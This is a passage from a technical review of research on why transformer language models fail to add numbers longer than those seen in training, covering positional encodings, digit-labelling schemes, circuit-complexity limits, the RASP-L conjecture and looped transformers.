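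Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that a one-column lookahead with random guesses would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. The measured scores are close to this, ranging from 94.6% to 98.0% depending on the model and on whether the prompt included a solved example. However, the calculation treats all 19 column totals from 0 to 18 as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9, which leaves the carry undecided, occurs in one column in ten rather than one in 19, and the prediction drops to 95%. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation underestimates both how often columns are undecided and how well the models guess, and the two errors roughly cancel.

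Adding more numbers at once gives another test, because larger carries leave more column totals undecided. With random digits, the undecided share is 10% for two numbers, 20% for three and 30% for four. These are the first-digit scores after one solved example:

| Numbers added | Baeumel and colleagues' prediction | Prediction with random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
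| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |

Accuracy falls as predicted, but Gemma's is higher than both predictions in every case, so a one-column lookahead is not the upper limit that Baeumel and colleagues take it to be. Part of Gemma's advantage could come from better guesses, because some carries are much more likely than others when three or more numbers are added.

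Llama-3 writes a three-digit answer as one token, so it has to choose all three digits at once. It got the first digit right at least 99% of the time on all five sets, so it could follow a carry through a column of 9 in a single pass. It writes six-digit sums as two tokens, and the first can depend on a carry from digits in the second. When that carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply. The short lookahead therefore seems to depend on which digits the model must produce next, not only on how much it can compute in one pass.

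These experiments suggest that the shortcut explains which sums models get wrong, but they do not yet show that it explains failure on longer numbers. Quirke and colleagues tested each model at the number length it was trained on, and Baeumel and colleagues used only three-digit and six-digit operands. Models that write the most significant digit first can also avoid the shortcut. The two-layer models learnt to follow long carry chains at lengths they had trained on, where every digit stayed in a familiar position.

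## Matching digits by place: why position is often the larger obstacle

Before a model can add a column, it has to find the two operand digits that belong to it. Those digits are always in the same places when every sum has the same length, but their positions change when the numbers are longer.

The tokens of `128+367=` occupy positions 1 to 8. The model predicts the first digit of the answer at the equals sign, position 8, and needs the hundreds digits, at positions 1 and 5. After training only on three-digit sums, it could have learnt one of two simple rules, which are to use the tokens at positions 1 and 5 or to use the tokens 7 and 3 places back. Both rules fail on `1285+3674=`, where the equals sign is at position 10 and the thousands digits, 1 and 3, are at positions 1 and 6. The first rule finds the 1 and the plus sign. The second finds 8 and 6, which are a tens digit and a hundreds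 digit. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) use a similar example to explain that models come to depend on fixed positions because lining them up is the simplest solution when the training data is regular.

The same calculation works for any length. Suppose both operands have n digits and the sum has no extra digit at the front. These are the distances from the token where the model predicts an answer digit back to the two operand digits it needs:

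| Format | To the first operand | To the second operand |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, or all three numbers reversed | 2n+1 | n |
| Only the answer reversed, column i from the right | n+2i | 2i−1 |

Reversing the digits does not solve the problem, because at least one of the distances still grows with n. A rule that works at every length has to locate digits relative to the plus and equals signs, for instance by counting back from each.

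Zhou and colleagues call arithmetic on positions the "most prohibitive aspect" of addition for a transformer. Their programming language, RASP-L, lets a program compare two positions or step to the next one, but not add or halve positions. They exclude these operations because position vectors that support such arithmetic over 20 tokens may not support it over 50, though they do not claim the limit is fundamental.

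They also tested copying a sequence, which involves no arithmetic. When every token in the sequence was different, models trained on up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. A model can do this by finding where the token it just wrote appears in the original and copying the next one. When the sequences contained only two kinds of token, that method no longer worked and the models failed on longer sequences, a failure that carries cannot explain.

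### Positions that training never reaches

With a learned absolute encoding, training adjusts only the vectors for positions that occur in the data. Leaving out the line break, a three-digit sum takes at most 12 tokens and a four-digit sum at least 14. After training on sums of up to three digits, the vectors from position 13 onwards therefore still have their random starting values, and the model has not been trained to treat a digit there like any other digit. This is probably also why Shintani's model failed when an extra zero shifted its familiar sums. The older sinusoidal version computes a vector for any position from a formula, but the rest of the network has never learnt to use the vectors for later positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues used this version, and it generalised poorly.

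*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* provides the clearest evidence that position can cause the collapse even without carries. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on 5,000 sums of up to five digits. Every model with absolute positions scored 100% on five digits, at most 3.1% on six and zero on ten or more. They then removed the carries, so that each column kept only its own last digit and 99 "plus" 35 gave 24. Models with relative positions succeeded on longer numbers in this task, but those with absolute positions still failed, although they almost always got the five leftmost digits right, the positions they had trained on.

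Training every position is not enough for addition, because the model still has to match the digits by place. Zhou and colleagues put several sums in each training text and shifted the text by random amounts, so that sums appeared everywhere in the model's window. Without further help, their models did no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, started the position numbers of each training sum at a random value and also found little length generalisation. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that absolute encoding does better than no encoding once all positions occur in training, but this result is across several tasks and not specific to addition.

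### Encoding distance, or encoding nothing

Relative encodings avoid the problem of untrained positions because they represent distances between tokens. The kind that worked best for Jelassi and colleagues uses a learned vector for each distance when computing the attention between two tokens. After training on five digits, their best model averaged 98.3% on 15-digit sums over three training runs, but only 18.2% on 20-digit sums. With the same encoding, accuracy at 15 digits ranged from 31.2% to 98.3% across the four combinations of model size and architecture.

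This experiment also removed part of the matching problem. The models read the whole sum at once and produced all the digits of the answer together. Jelassi and colleagues added padding symbols after shorter numbers so that every operand had the same width. If the test allows three digits, 12+39 becomes `1 2 _ + 3 9 _`, where the underscore stands for padding, and the two tens digits are four places apart. The two hundreds digits in 999+345 are also four places apart. For operands of equal length, matching digits are therefore always the same distance apart, whereas in ordinary text the distance changes. A relative encoding can use this fixed distance.

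Once these models could mostly find the right digits, carries became the main difficulty. Nearly all the 20-digit sums they got wrong had at least three carries, including at least two in a row.

Another approach is to leave out the position encoding. A model that writes from left to right can still compute positions, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. If the token at position t spreads its attention evenly, the start marker gets a share of 1/t. The model can recover t from that share, and Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that later layers can then compute relative distances. They trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, with three runs each, and found that having no encoding gave the best average rank for generalisation to longer inputs. The relative encoding from the T5 model ranked second. Rotary encoding, which many large language models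 use, did little better than absolute positions.

A model can have a good average rank and still not generalise far. By one later estimate, the addition models in this study stayed accurate only up to 1.125 times their training length. A model without position encoding also needs more than one layer. Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer model of this kind must give the same first digit for any two questions that contain the same tokens and end in the same token. Its answers to `128+367=` and `821+763=` must therefore start with the same digit, although the correct answers are 495 and 1584. They calculate that such a model could get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right.

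Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separate unfamiliar distances from unfamiliar positions. They trained eight-layer models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay but kept the text at 256 tokens, so the models had trained on every position. Models with no positional encoding generalised best to new delays, and those with rotary encoding generalised worst. New distances alone can therefore cause failure, even when the encoding is based on distance. The experiment tested copying, not addition, and the main results are for the best of five runs, with the models given the correct earlier tokens when accuracy was measured. The advantage of having no encoding disappeared in smaller models, and some models with no encoding performed poorly even at the delays they had trained on.

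### Random spacing

Shen and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on fixed positions by inserting spaces at random points in each training example. For instance, 239+821 might become `2 39 +8 21`, so a given digit could appear at many different positions. Their models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on sums of two to ten digits and wrote out each column's addition before the answer. Without random spaces, accuracy fell from 100% at ten digits to zero at 11, because the models left out digits and stopped after ten steps. With random spaces, accuracy was 99% at 11 digits, 9% at 12 and zero at 13.

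Spacing discourages the model from learning the wrong rule but doesn't teach it the right one, which may be why it let the model handle only one more digit. Shen and colleagues achieved a larger gain by removing the position encoding and attaching a random tag to each token, so that the model could distinguish two 7s in different places. Removing the encoding without adding tags did not work well for addition in models trained from random weights.

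### Three ways to label a column

The most successful remedies label the digits so that those with the same place value share a label. The model can then find its two digits by looking for the label, at any distance. Here are three ways to label 653+49=702:

| Method | Text of the sum | Units label | Tens label | Hundreds label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | `a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2` | d | c | b |
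| Abacus embeddings | `356+94=207` | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position coupling | `$653+049=2070$` | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, which are extra tokens placed before the digits. After the model writes `c` in its answer, it can find the earlier `c`s and read the digits that follow them, 5 and 4. The same method made copying easy when every token was different. The table shows the plain format, but hints also work with reversed digits.

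McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. These embeddings put the labels in the position encoding instead of the text. The researchers write all three numbers in reverse, without padding, and count the digits from the start of each number, so the units come first and get the same label however long the numbers are. The plus and equals signs get the label 0. Each label selects a learned vector, which the model adds to the digit's own vector.

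Position coupling works almost the same way, but Cho and colleagues reverse only the answer and pad the numbers with zeros. In the example, 653 + 049, the digits of each operand are labelled 6, 7 and 8 from left to right. The digits of the reversed answer, 2070, are labelled 8, 7, 6 and 5, with 5 reserved for a possible extra leading digit in the sum. The plus and equals signs are both labelled 9, and the dollar signs are labelled 0.

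Longer numbers could also need labels of this kind that were never trained, so all three methods start the labels at a random value during training. For Abacus embeddings, the starting value is between 1 and 100. A 20-digit sum that starts at 100 trains the labels up to about 120, even though the model never sees a 120-digit number. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot work beyond the labels it has trained.

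Cho and colleagues show that little computation remains once the digits have labels. They construct a one-layer transformer with two attention heads that adds numbers of up to 2^⌊(d−17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the model's vectors. With d = 37, this allows 1,022 digits. To write the 7 in 702, one head finds the hundreds digits, 6 and 0. The other attends to the tens column, where the operand digits 5 and 4 total 9 but the model has just written 0, so the units must have produced a carry, which makes the tens carry into the hundreds. The attention patterns of the heads in a small trained model closely resembled those in the constructed one.

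### How far the labels extend addition

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) combined index hints, which a different group had introduced, with three other techniques. The first was reversing the digits. The second was FIRE, a relative position encoding that applies a learned function to the ratio of the distance between two tokens to the current position, both on a logarithmic scale. This ratio always lies between 0 and 1, however long the text is. The third was numbering the positions in each training example with random increasing values from a range larger than the test would need.

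The main results for the labelling methods all use exact match, but the studies summarise their training runs differently:

| Study | Trained up to | Tested at | Accuracy | Summary of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 40 digits | 100 digits | Over 98% | Best of ten |
| McLeish and colleagues | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% | Mean of three |
| Cho and colleagues | 30 digits | 200 digits | Over 95% | Median of eight |

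The best of ten runs shows what a method can achieve, but it may be much better than a typical run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models with the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. All ten were perfect at trained lengths, but on longer sums they ranged, as McLeish and colleagues note, from nearly perfect at 100 digits to 0% at 90. Changing only the order of the training data also made a large difference. Larger models were no more reliable. One with 5 million parameters reached 80% at 100 digits, better than one with 268 million.

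Position coupling was much more consistent, but its scores also come with a caveat. In the experiments that varied training length, Cho and colleagues picked the version of each model with the lowest error on a validation set of 200-digit sums, although the models did not train on those sums.

Both groups also varied the training length. The table gives the longest sums that their models could add reliably, by each study's own standard:

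| Trained up to | Zhou, Alon and colleagues, best run | Cho and colleagues, median run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 | 70 |
| 20 digits | 25 | 135 |
| 30 digits | 45 | 200 |
| 40 digits | 100 | 200 |

The two values of 200 are the highest possible, because Cho and colleagues provided labels only for sums of up to that length. In another experiment, a model trained on up to 160 digits did well at 500. Index hints did worse in their tests, though they had to write their own version because the original code was unavailable. It extended from 30 digits to no more than 50 and failed completely at 70. This may be partly because the model has to write the hints as well as the digits, which doubles the length of the answer. It also has to connect each hint with the digit beside it, whereas a position label is already part of the digit's vector.

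A standard transformer with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when McLeish and colleagues also fed the input back in at each layer and ran the same group of layers twice. These position labels therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and the changes to the network's design removed much of the remaining error.

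### Evidence from the errors

Zhou, Alon and colleagues showed how much index hints contribute by training models without them on numbers of up to 40 digits. Models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, in every run. Models with rotary encoding or Kerple, another relative encoding, were moderately accurate at trained lengths but failed on longer sums. The digits were reversed in all these tests, so difficult carries are an unlikely cause.

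Zhou, Alon and colleagues also found that when models trained on ten digits without hints tried to add 11-digit numbers, they often summed digits next to the correct ones. The researchers then rewrote the sums so that matching digits stood side by side, as in `A1B1,A2B2,A3B3`. This did not help, because the model still had to keep track of which pair it had reached, and it now put its results in the wrong place in the answer.

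In the models with hints, errors were about equally common with and without carries, so carries were not the main remaining obstacle. This differs from Jelassi and colleagues' finding, but their models had to produce every digit at once, so they could not use an earlier digit of the answer to work out a carry. Excluding two runs that scored near zero, more than 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers from the models with FIRE had a single wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly along the number. A model that matched digits to the wrong positions would usually get many digits wrong, so these errors look more like occasional slips.

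### Do the labels give away too much?

A child learning column addition has to learn to line up the digits. Index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling do this for the model, so critics can object that the model has learnt only the easier half of the task. Whoever chooses the labels has to know the structure of addition, and would have to design new labels for a different problem. Zhou, Alon and colleagues make a related complaint about earlier changes to position encodings and attention, calling some of them "overly ad-hoc", although their own recipe depends on index hints.

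Cho and colleagues accept most of this. They say they aim to build the *known* structure of a task into a transformer, and that they deliberately chose tasks whose structure is explicit. They leave open how a model could find suitable labels by itself when the structure is hidden, as in most ordinary language. They also adapted their labels to other tasks, including a two-dimensional one, counting the mines around each square of a Minesweeper board, but each task needed its own labelling scheme.

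McLeish and colleagues defend their labels, called Abacus embeddings, as a way to study whether a model that knows where each digit belongs can apply the rule to longer numbers. They also argue that the labels could fit into a general language model because they apply only to digits. Combining the labels with FIRE or rotary encoding improved addition compared with either encoding alone. The labels also helped models sort lists containing longer numbers than those in training. But the researchers did not test any natural-language tasks, so it is unclear how the labels would work in a model that handles both text and numbers.

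The objection is a good reason not to describe these models as having discovered addition, but it does not weaken the case that position was an obstacle. The labels don't show how to add two digits or when to carry, so the models still had to learn both from short sums. They could then add much longer numbers, which suggests that matching the digits was a large part of what had been missing. However, all three headline results also rely on reversed answers, which make the carries easier. The results show that position is the larger obstacle when answers are reversed, but not that it always is. Index hints alone did not fix plain answers on longer hard-carry sums.

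## Why fitting short sums does not select the general rule

Training adjusts a model until it gets its training sums right. If those sums have at most four digits, many different rules would do equally well, although they disagree about longer sums:

| Rule | 91234+15678 | 99999+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 106912 | 100000 |
| Add only the last four digits of each number | 6912 | 10000 |
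| Add every column, but look for carries only in the next four columns to the right, and assume none if all four total 9 | 106912 | 00000 |
| Answer 5 if either number has more than four digits | 5 | 5 |

All four rules are correct on every sum of up to four digits, so they fit the training data equally well and get the same score on a test at the same lengths. Which rule a model learns depends on what its layers can compute and which rules are easiest to learn in training.

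### Dropping the extra digits

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, found that their models ignored the extra digits in numbers longer than those in training. They trained six-layer models with learned absolute positions on 100,000 sums in which the longer number had exactly four digits. The operands were in plain order with leading zeros, and the answers were reversed. The models could then add shorter numbers, which they had never seen, but on longer ones they computed `(a mod 10^4) + (b mod 10^4)`, which adds the numbers formed by the last four digits of each operand. Models trained on five digits kept the last five.

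The padding helps to explain this. In a four-digit sum with zeros in front, both operands have 0 in the fifth column, so the fifth digit of the answer is the carry from the fourth column. From the sixth column on, the answer is always 0. A model can get these digits right without using any operand digit beyond the fourth. Shintani's model had a similar shortcut when it treated the hundreds digit as a carry flag.

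Xu and colleagues tested their explanation on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. If the modulus is 100, only the last two digits of each number matter, so dropping the higher digits does no harm. If it is 101, dropping them removes a multiple of 10,000 from the sum, and the remainder stays the same only when that multiple is divisible by 101. This happens about once in 101 sums. It never happens with five-digit numbers, because the two dropped digits add up to 18 at most. These are the results for models trained on four digits:

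| Modulus | Predicted accuracy on long numbers | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 33.3% | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% |
| 151 | 0.66% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% |

The match is good evidence that the models were dropping digits, since a model that had broken down would not be expected to score 33% with a modulus of 150. It also shows that length generalisation can be perfect for an uninteresting reason. The model with a modulus of 100 handles nine-digit numbers because it needs only two of the nine digits.

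Xu and colleagues also present the digit-dropping rule as a theorem, but this part is weaker. The training data cover only cases where the higher digits are 0, so a model could fit the data and still apply the column rule to new columns. The proof in effect assumes that this does not happen, which only the experiments establish.

A companion theorem predicts that models with relative positions will almost always succeed on longer sums. After training on n digits, the probability of failure is below 1 in 10^(n−1), or 1 in 10,000 for five digits. Even if this rate applied to each digit of the answer separately, a 20-digit sum would go wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Jelassi and colleagues' best model, which Xu and colleagues cite in support, got more than 80% of 20-digit sums wrong. The theorem assumes that the model finds matching digits at any length, but in practice models often fail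 to do this.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The models may drop digits because a transformer cannot implement the general rule. It has a fixed number of layers, and longer sums can have longer carry chains. Complexity theory, which studies the resources that different problems need, can settle whether this is so.

A circuit, in this sense, is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, and its size is the total number of gates. Two classes of problem matter here:

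- **AC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of every length and a size that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- **TC⁰** has the same limits on depth and size but adds majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a shallow circuit count.

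Addition is in AC⁰ because of carry lookahead. For each column, a circuit can use a separate AND gate to check each place where an incoming carry could start, then combine the results with one OR gate. Longer numbers need more gates but not more depth.

Multiplication is not in AC⁰, because it can be used to count. For example, putting a zero in front of each entry in the list 1, 0, 1 gives 010001. Multiplying this by 010101 gives 101020101, whose middle pair of digits, 02, is the number of 1s in the list. Longer lists need more zeros between the entries. A circuit that can multiply can therefore tell whether most entries in a list are 1s, and Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky showed in 1987 that AC⁰ circuits cannot do that. Adding a long list of numbers is not in AC⁰ for the same reason. Both problems are in TC⁰.

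A transformer with a fixed number of layers is much like a circuit of fixed depth. How powerful it is depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each internal number. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer of polynomial size can solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit rises to TC⁰. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, worked out how long a model's vectors must be to answer directly at each level of precision, where n is the number of digits:

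| Task | Fixed precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Grows at most with n² | Constant |
| Adding a list of numbers | Grows faster than any polynomial | Constant |
| Multiplying two numbers | Grows faster than any polynomial | Grows at most with n² |

Models with three and five layers, trained in either a 16-bit or a 32-bit number format, stayed above 94% accuracy on sums of two numbers with up to 32 digits. On sums of three binary numbers, the 32-bit models were nearly perfect, while the 16-bit models' accuracy dropped sharply between seven and ten digits. The gap was similar for multiplication. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, cutting the precision to 4 bits lowered accuracy on three-number sums by almost 20%.

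These results show that precision matters in practice, but the theorem does not explain all of them. It concerns adding ever longer lists of numbers, whereas AC⁰ circuits can add any fixed quantity of numbers, including three. The 16-bit models probably failed on three-number sums because low precision made the task harder to learn, not because it made the task impossible.

Theoretical results show that a transformer can express ordinary addition at either level of precision, so an inability to express it does not explain why accuracy collapses on longer sums. The point of collapse also moves with the longest training sum, whereas a limit on what the model can compute would stay in the same place whatever the training data. Nogueira and colleagues' smallest model could add 60-digit numbers after training on sums of that length, but almost always failed after training on sums of up to 50 digits.

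### Where layers really do run out

Some arithmetic is too hard for a transformer to answer directly. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied nested expressions such as `((2+3)×(4−1))÷5` and systems of linear equations. All the numbers are remainders modulo a fixed prime, so each can be a single token. This removes carries and place values, so the difficulty comes from the structure of the problem.

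They prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, polynomial size and logarithmic precision cannot answer either kind of problem directly once the inputs are long enough. The proof relies on the widely accepted assumption that TC⁰ is different from NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the experiments, direct answers failed as expected, with accuracy mostly below 60%.

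A transformer of constant size can evaluate nested expressions of any length if it writes a step-by-step trace. Feng and colleagues construct one with five layers and five attention heads per layer. On each line of the trace, it carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Each pass through the layers can build on what the model has already written, so the number of successive steps can grow with the length of the trace.

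A trace lets a fixed-depth transformer evaluate nested expressions that it otherwise could not. But a transformer can already add two numbers without a trace, so if a trace improves length generalisation in addition, it must do so by making the general rule easier to learn or to carry out reliably.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Knowing that a transformer could represent the general rule does not tell us whether training will find it. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the answer depends on how simple the rule is for a transformer. They measure simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, the small language they used to write out carry lookahead. A transformer that has fully learnt its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs, they propose, if three conditions hold:

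- **Realisability.** One transformer, with one set of weights, can perform the task at every length.
- **Simplicity.** Someone can write that solution as a RASP-L program.
- **Diversity.** The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other inputs.

The intuition behind the conjecture is that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. If a shortcut fits the data and is shorter than the general rule, the model will learn the shortcut.

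Realisability is a stricter requirement than the circuit results impose, since they allow a different circuit for each length. It is also why RASP-L does not allow arithmetic on token positions. For example, finding the middle of an unlabelled sum requires halving a position, and a model might need a new set of position vectors to do this at each length.

Under the conjecture, reversed addition is easier in the precise sense that its program is shorter. After writing a digit in reversed order, the model can compare it with the two operand digits in the same column to work out whether that column produced a carry. In plain order, the program needs extra lines for carry lookahead. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, is harder still. The running result never appears in the text, and Zhou and colleagues found no RASP-L program that answers parity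 directly.

Two of their experiments show what the conjecture can predict. In the first, models learnt to count from one number to another, which a short program can do. Models trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly through 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, models did not generalise at all, which fits the diversity condition.

In the other experiment, the model had to determine whether a string of 20 bits was all 1s. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so the model could have ignored them. In the test, any 0 was among those five, yet the model got every answer right. A single line of RASP-L can search the whole string for a 0, whereas ignoring the last five bits would take extra code.

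Xu and colleagues' models did the opposite, ignoring digits that had always been 0 in training. The conjecture may explain the difference. A model can search for a 0 in the same way anywhere in a string, but it has to find the digits of a new column before it can add them. Without labels, leaving out the new columns may well be simpler. Neither study tested this explanation.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their conjecture. It does not predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably infeasible, so it is hard to know in advance whether the data are diverse enough. Several lines of RASP-L can sometimes fit into one transformer layer, so program length is only a rough measure of difficulty. RASP-L is also poorly suited to some tasks that transformers can do well, such as linear regression. Zhou and colleagues do not claim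 that trained models contain anything like the programs. The conjecture is meant to predict which tasks models will generalise on, and it is too informal to prove.

### What mathematicians have been able to prove

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner selects from the transformers that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks one that is close to the simplest, as measured by a score based on the number of layers, the size of the weights and similar quantities. The score also penalises attention that depends on the positions of distant tokens, which could fail at distances that never occur in training.

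The theorem guarantees that for some tasks, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on every input of up to n tokens, twice the length it was fitted to. These tasks must have a single solution for all lengths that uses position only through signals that repeat at a fixed interval and distances between tokens up to some fixed maximum. Matching digits in an unlabelled sum get further apart as the numbers get longer, so no fixed maximum is enough for every length, and a solution for addition would have to match digits in some other way.

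This guarantee has two major limitations. Ordinary training does not minimise the score, although the paper argues that the usual starting weights have a similar effect. The theorem also gives no way to work out what length is "large enough", so it could be any length.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a fully formal relative of RASP-L whose programs count how many earlier tokens meet a condition. Suppose we know that the right program is no larger than a given size, and we can see the correct output for every input up to some length. If that length is great enough, only one rule fits. The paper shows that for programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program. The same is true of the corresponding transformers.

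The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method of deciding whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. No such method exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn an equation into a C-RASP program that accepts an input only if it encodes a solution. To tell this program apart from one that rejects everything, a learner must see an input long enough to contain a solution. If we could always calculate that length, we could check every input up to that length and solve Hilbert's problem.

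For transformers with fixed precision, a sufficient input length does exist and can be calculated. It grows exponentially with the size of the model, and in the worst case the learner needs inputs that long.

Both results concern the worst case, and programs that accept or reject an input instead of writing an answer. They rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that addition needs very long training sums. Cho and colleagues' models, which went from 30 digits to 200, suggest that with labels it does not. Barman and colleagues argued from philosophy that success on any finite set of sums leaves other rules open. Yang and colleagues' result is a mathematical counterpart, because it applies even when we limit the size of the rule and show the learner every short example.

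### Repeating the same layers

If a fixed number of layers makes the general rule hard to learn, using more layers for longer inputs should help. A looped transformer does this by running the same group of layers repeatedly. It still gives a direct answer, because it writes no intermediate steps as text.

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, tested this on binary addition, with answers in plain order and no position encoding. They had in mind a simple method that a loop could repeat. Add each column without carrying, write the carries as a separate number shifted one place to the left, and then add the two results in the same way. For 011+001, which is 3+1, it goes like this:

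| Round | Column sums without carries | Carries, shifted left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The answer is 100, or 4. Each round is easy and works the same way at every length, but a long carry chain needs many rounds.

The models were trained on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and were still almost perfect on numbers 10 digits longer than the training maximum. Extra depth alone is not enough to achieve this, since an ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the repeated block failed at that length. Running the block exactly 20 times for every sum helped somewhat, but less than matching the number of runs to the length of the sum.

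Fan and colleagues had to specify how many rounds the model should use for each training example, but they did not have to show it any intermediate results. For addition, the number of rounds was the number of digits. The main test results also use the correct number of rounds. When the researchers instead chose the round at which the model was most confident, accuracy on addition was about as good, partly because the answer tended to stop changing once it was right.

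Looping may help with position as well as depth, so the gain doesn't establish that depth was the main obstacle. Fan and colleagues' looped models could also copy long binary strings, a task that involves no carries but at which ordinary models fail. Their program for copying moves the whole string one place per round, so it never has to find a distant token. The looped models also produced all the digits of the answer at once instead of one at a time. Versions that did this without looping generalised less well, so the change in output cannot account for the whole gain.

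In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) achieved much greater generalisation on nested expressions. Feng and colleagues showed that a fixed number of layers cannot solve this kind of problem. Ito and Puri's model finds the innermost brackets, evaluates their contents in parallel, and repeats. With arithmetic modulo 10, `((2+3)*4)` becomes `(5*4)` and then 0. The number of rounds equals the depth of nesting, and the model stops by itself when no brackets remain.

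After training on expressions with one or two levels of nesting, the model solved every test problem at depths from 3 to 30. Training used only the expressions and their final values, without intermediate results or the number of rounds. The tests covered arithmetic, logic and operations on lists, with 100 problems at each depth, and the longest problem had more than 41,000 tokens. The models had between 280 and 4,416 parameters. Training succeeded in all ten runs for arithmetic and in nine out of ten for each of the other tasks.

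This needs less supervision than Fan and colleagues' method, but much more of the solution is built into the network. The input must have brackets around every operation. The network has a special mechanism that tracks how deeply each token is nested, and its attention cannot reach outside the brackets it is working on. Ito and colleagues also trained standard looped transformers on the same problems and told them how many rounds to use. On arithmetic, the version with learned positions scored 100% at two levels of nesting and 10% at three, which is no better than chance. The comparison is rough because only one run in five with each position encoding learnt the arithmetic training problems well enough to include, but accuracy dropped just as sharply in the standard models that learnt the logic task.

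A model that can repeat a step will therefore still fail on longer inputs if the step it learned works only on short ones. Ito and colleagues' design makes a general step easy to learn because brackets mark exactly which tokens belong together. An ordinary sum has no such marks, and a carry can link columns at opposite ends of the number. Ito and colleagues say their model does not directly support long addition with carries.

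## Reversed output: what it fixes and what it leaves

Reversing the answer changes only the order in which the model writes the digits, not the network or the sums it trains on. This makes every carry easy to work out. But in a longer sum, the model still has to find the right operand digits and stop at the right point.

### Recovering the carry

When a model starts with the units, every carry comes from a column it has already dealt with. The carry itself never appears in the text, so the model has to work it out from digits that do. Zhou and colleagues do this with a short rule in their RASP-L program for reversed addition. Let `a` and `b` be the operand digits in the previous column, and `s` the answer digit the model has just written for it:

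```
carry = 1   if a + b > 9, or if a + b = 9 and s = 0
carry = 0   otherwise
```

The written digit matters only when the operand digits total 9. Such a column passes on a carry only if it received one, and in that case its answer digit is 0 instead of 9. Here is the rule applied to 4356+1647=6003, which the model writes as 3006:

| Column | Total of operand digits | How the model knows the incoming carry | Digit written |
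|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | No carry enters the first column | 3 |
| Tens | 9 | The units total 13, so there is a carry | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | The tens total 9 and their digit is 0, so there is a carry | 0 |
| Thousands | 5 | The hundreds total 9 and their digit is 0, so there is a carry | 6 |

If the first number is 4352 instead, the units total 9 and the model writes 9. Each later column then follows a written 9, so it receives no carry, and the sum is 5999. In plain order, the model would have to look three columns ahead to choose between 6 and 5 as its first digit. In reversed order, it needs only five digits at any step, however long the carry chain is: two from the current column, two from the previous one and the digit it has just written.

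Lee and colleagues state a simpler version as a lemma, the counterpart of their result for plain order. An algorithm that writes the least significant digit first needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry from the previous one at each step. The lemma assumes the carry is known, but a transformer that writes a direct answer has to look at the previous column again to recover it.

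The same rule works when the operands are also reversed, because it depends only on the order of the answer's digits. Reversing the operands can make the matching digits easier to find, since their distances from each answer digit then stay the same throughout a sum. In both versions, though, at least one distance still changes with the length of the numbers.

### Faster learning at trained lengths

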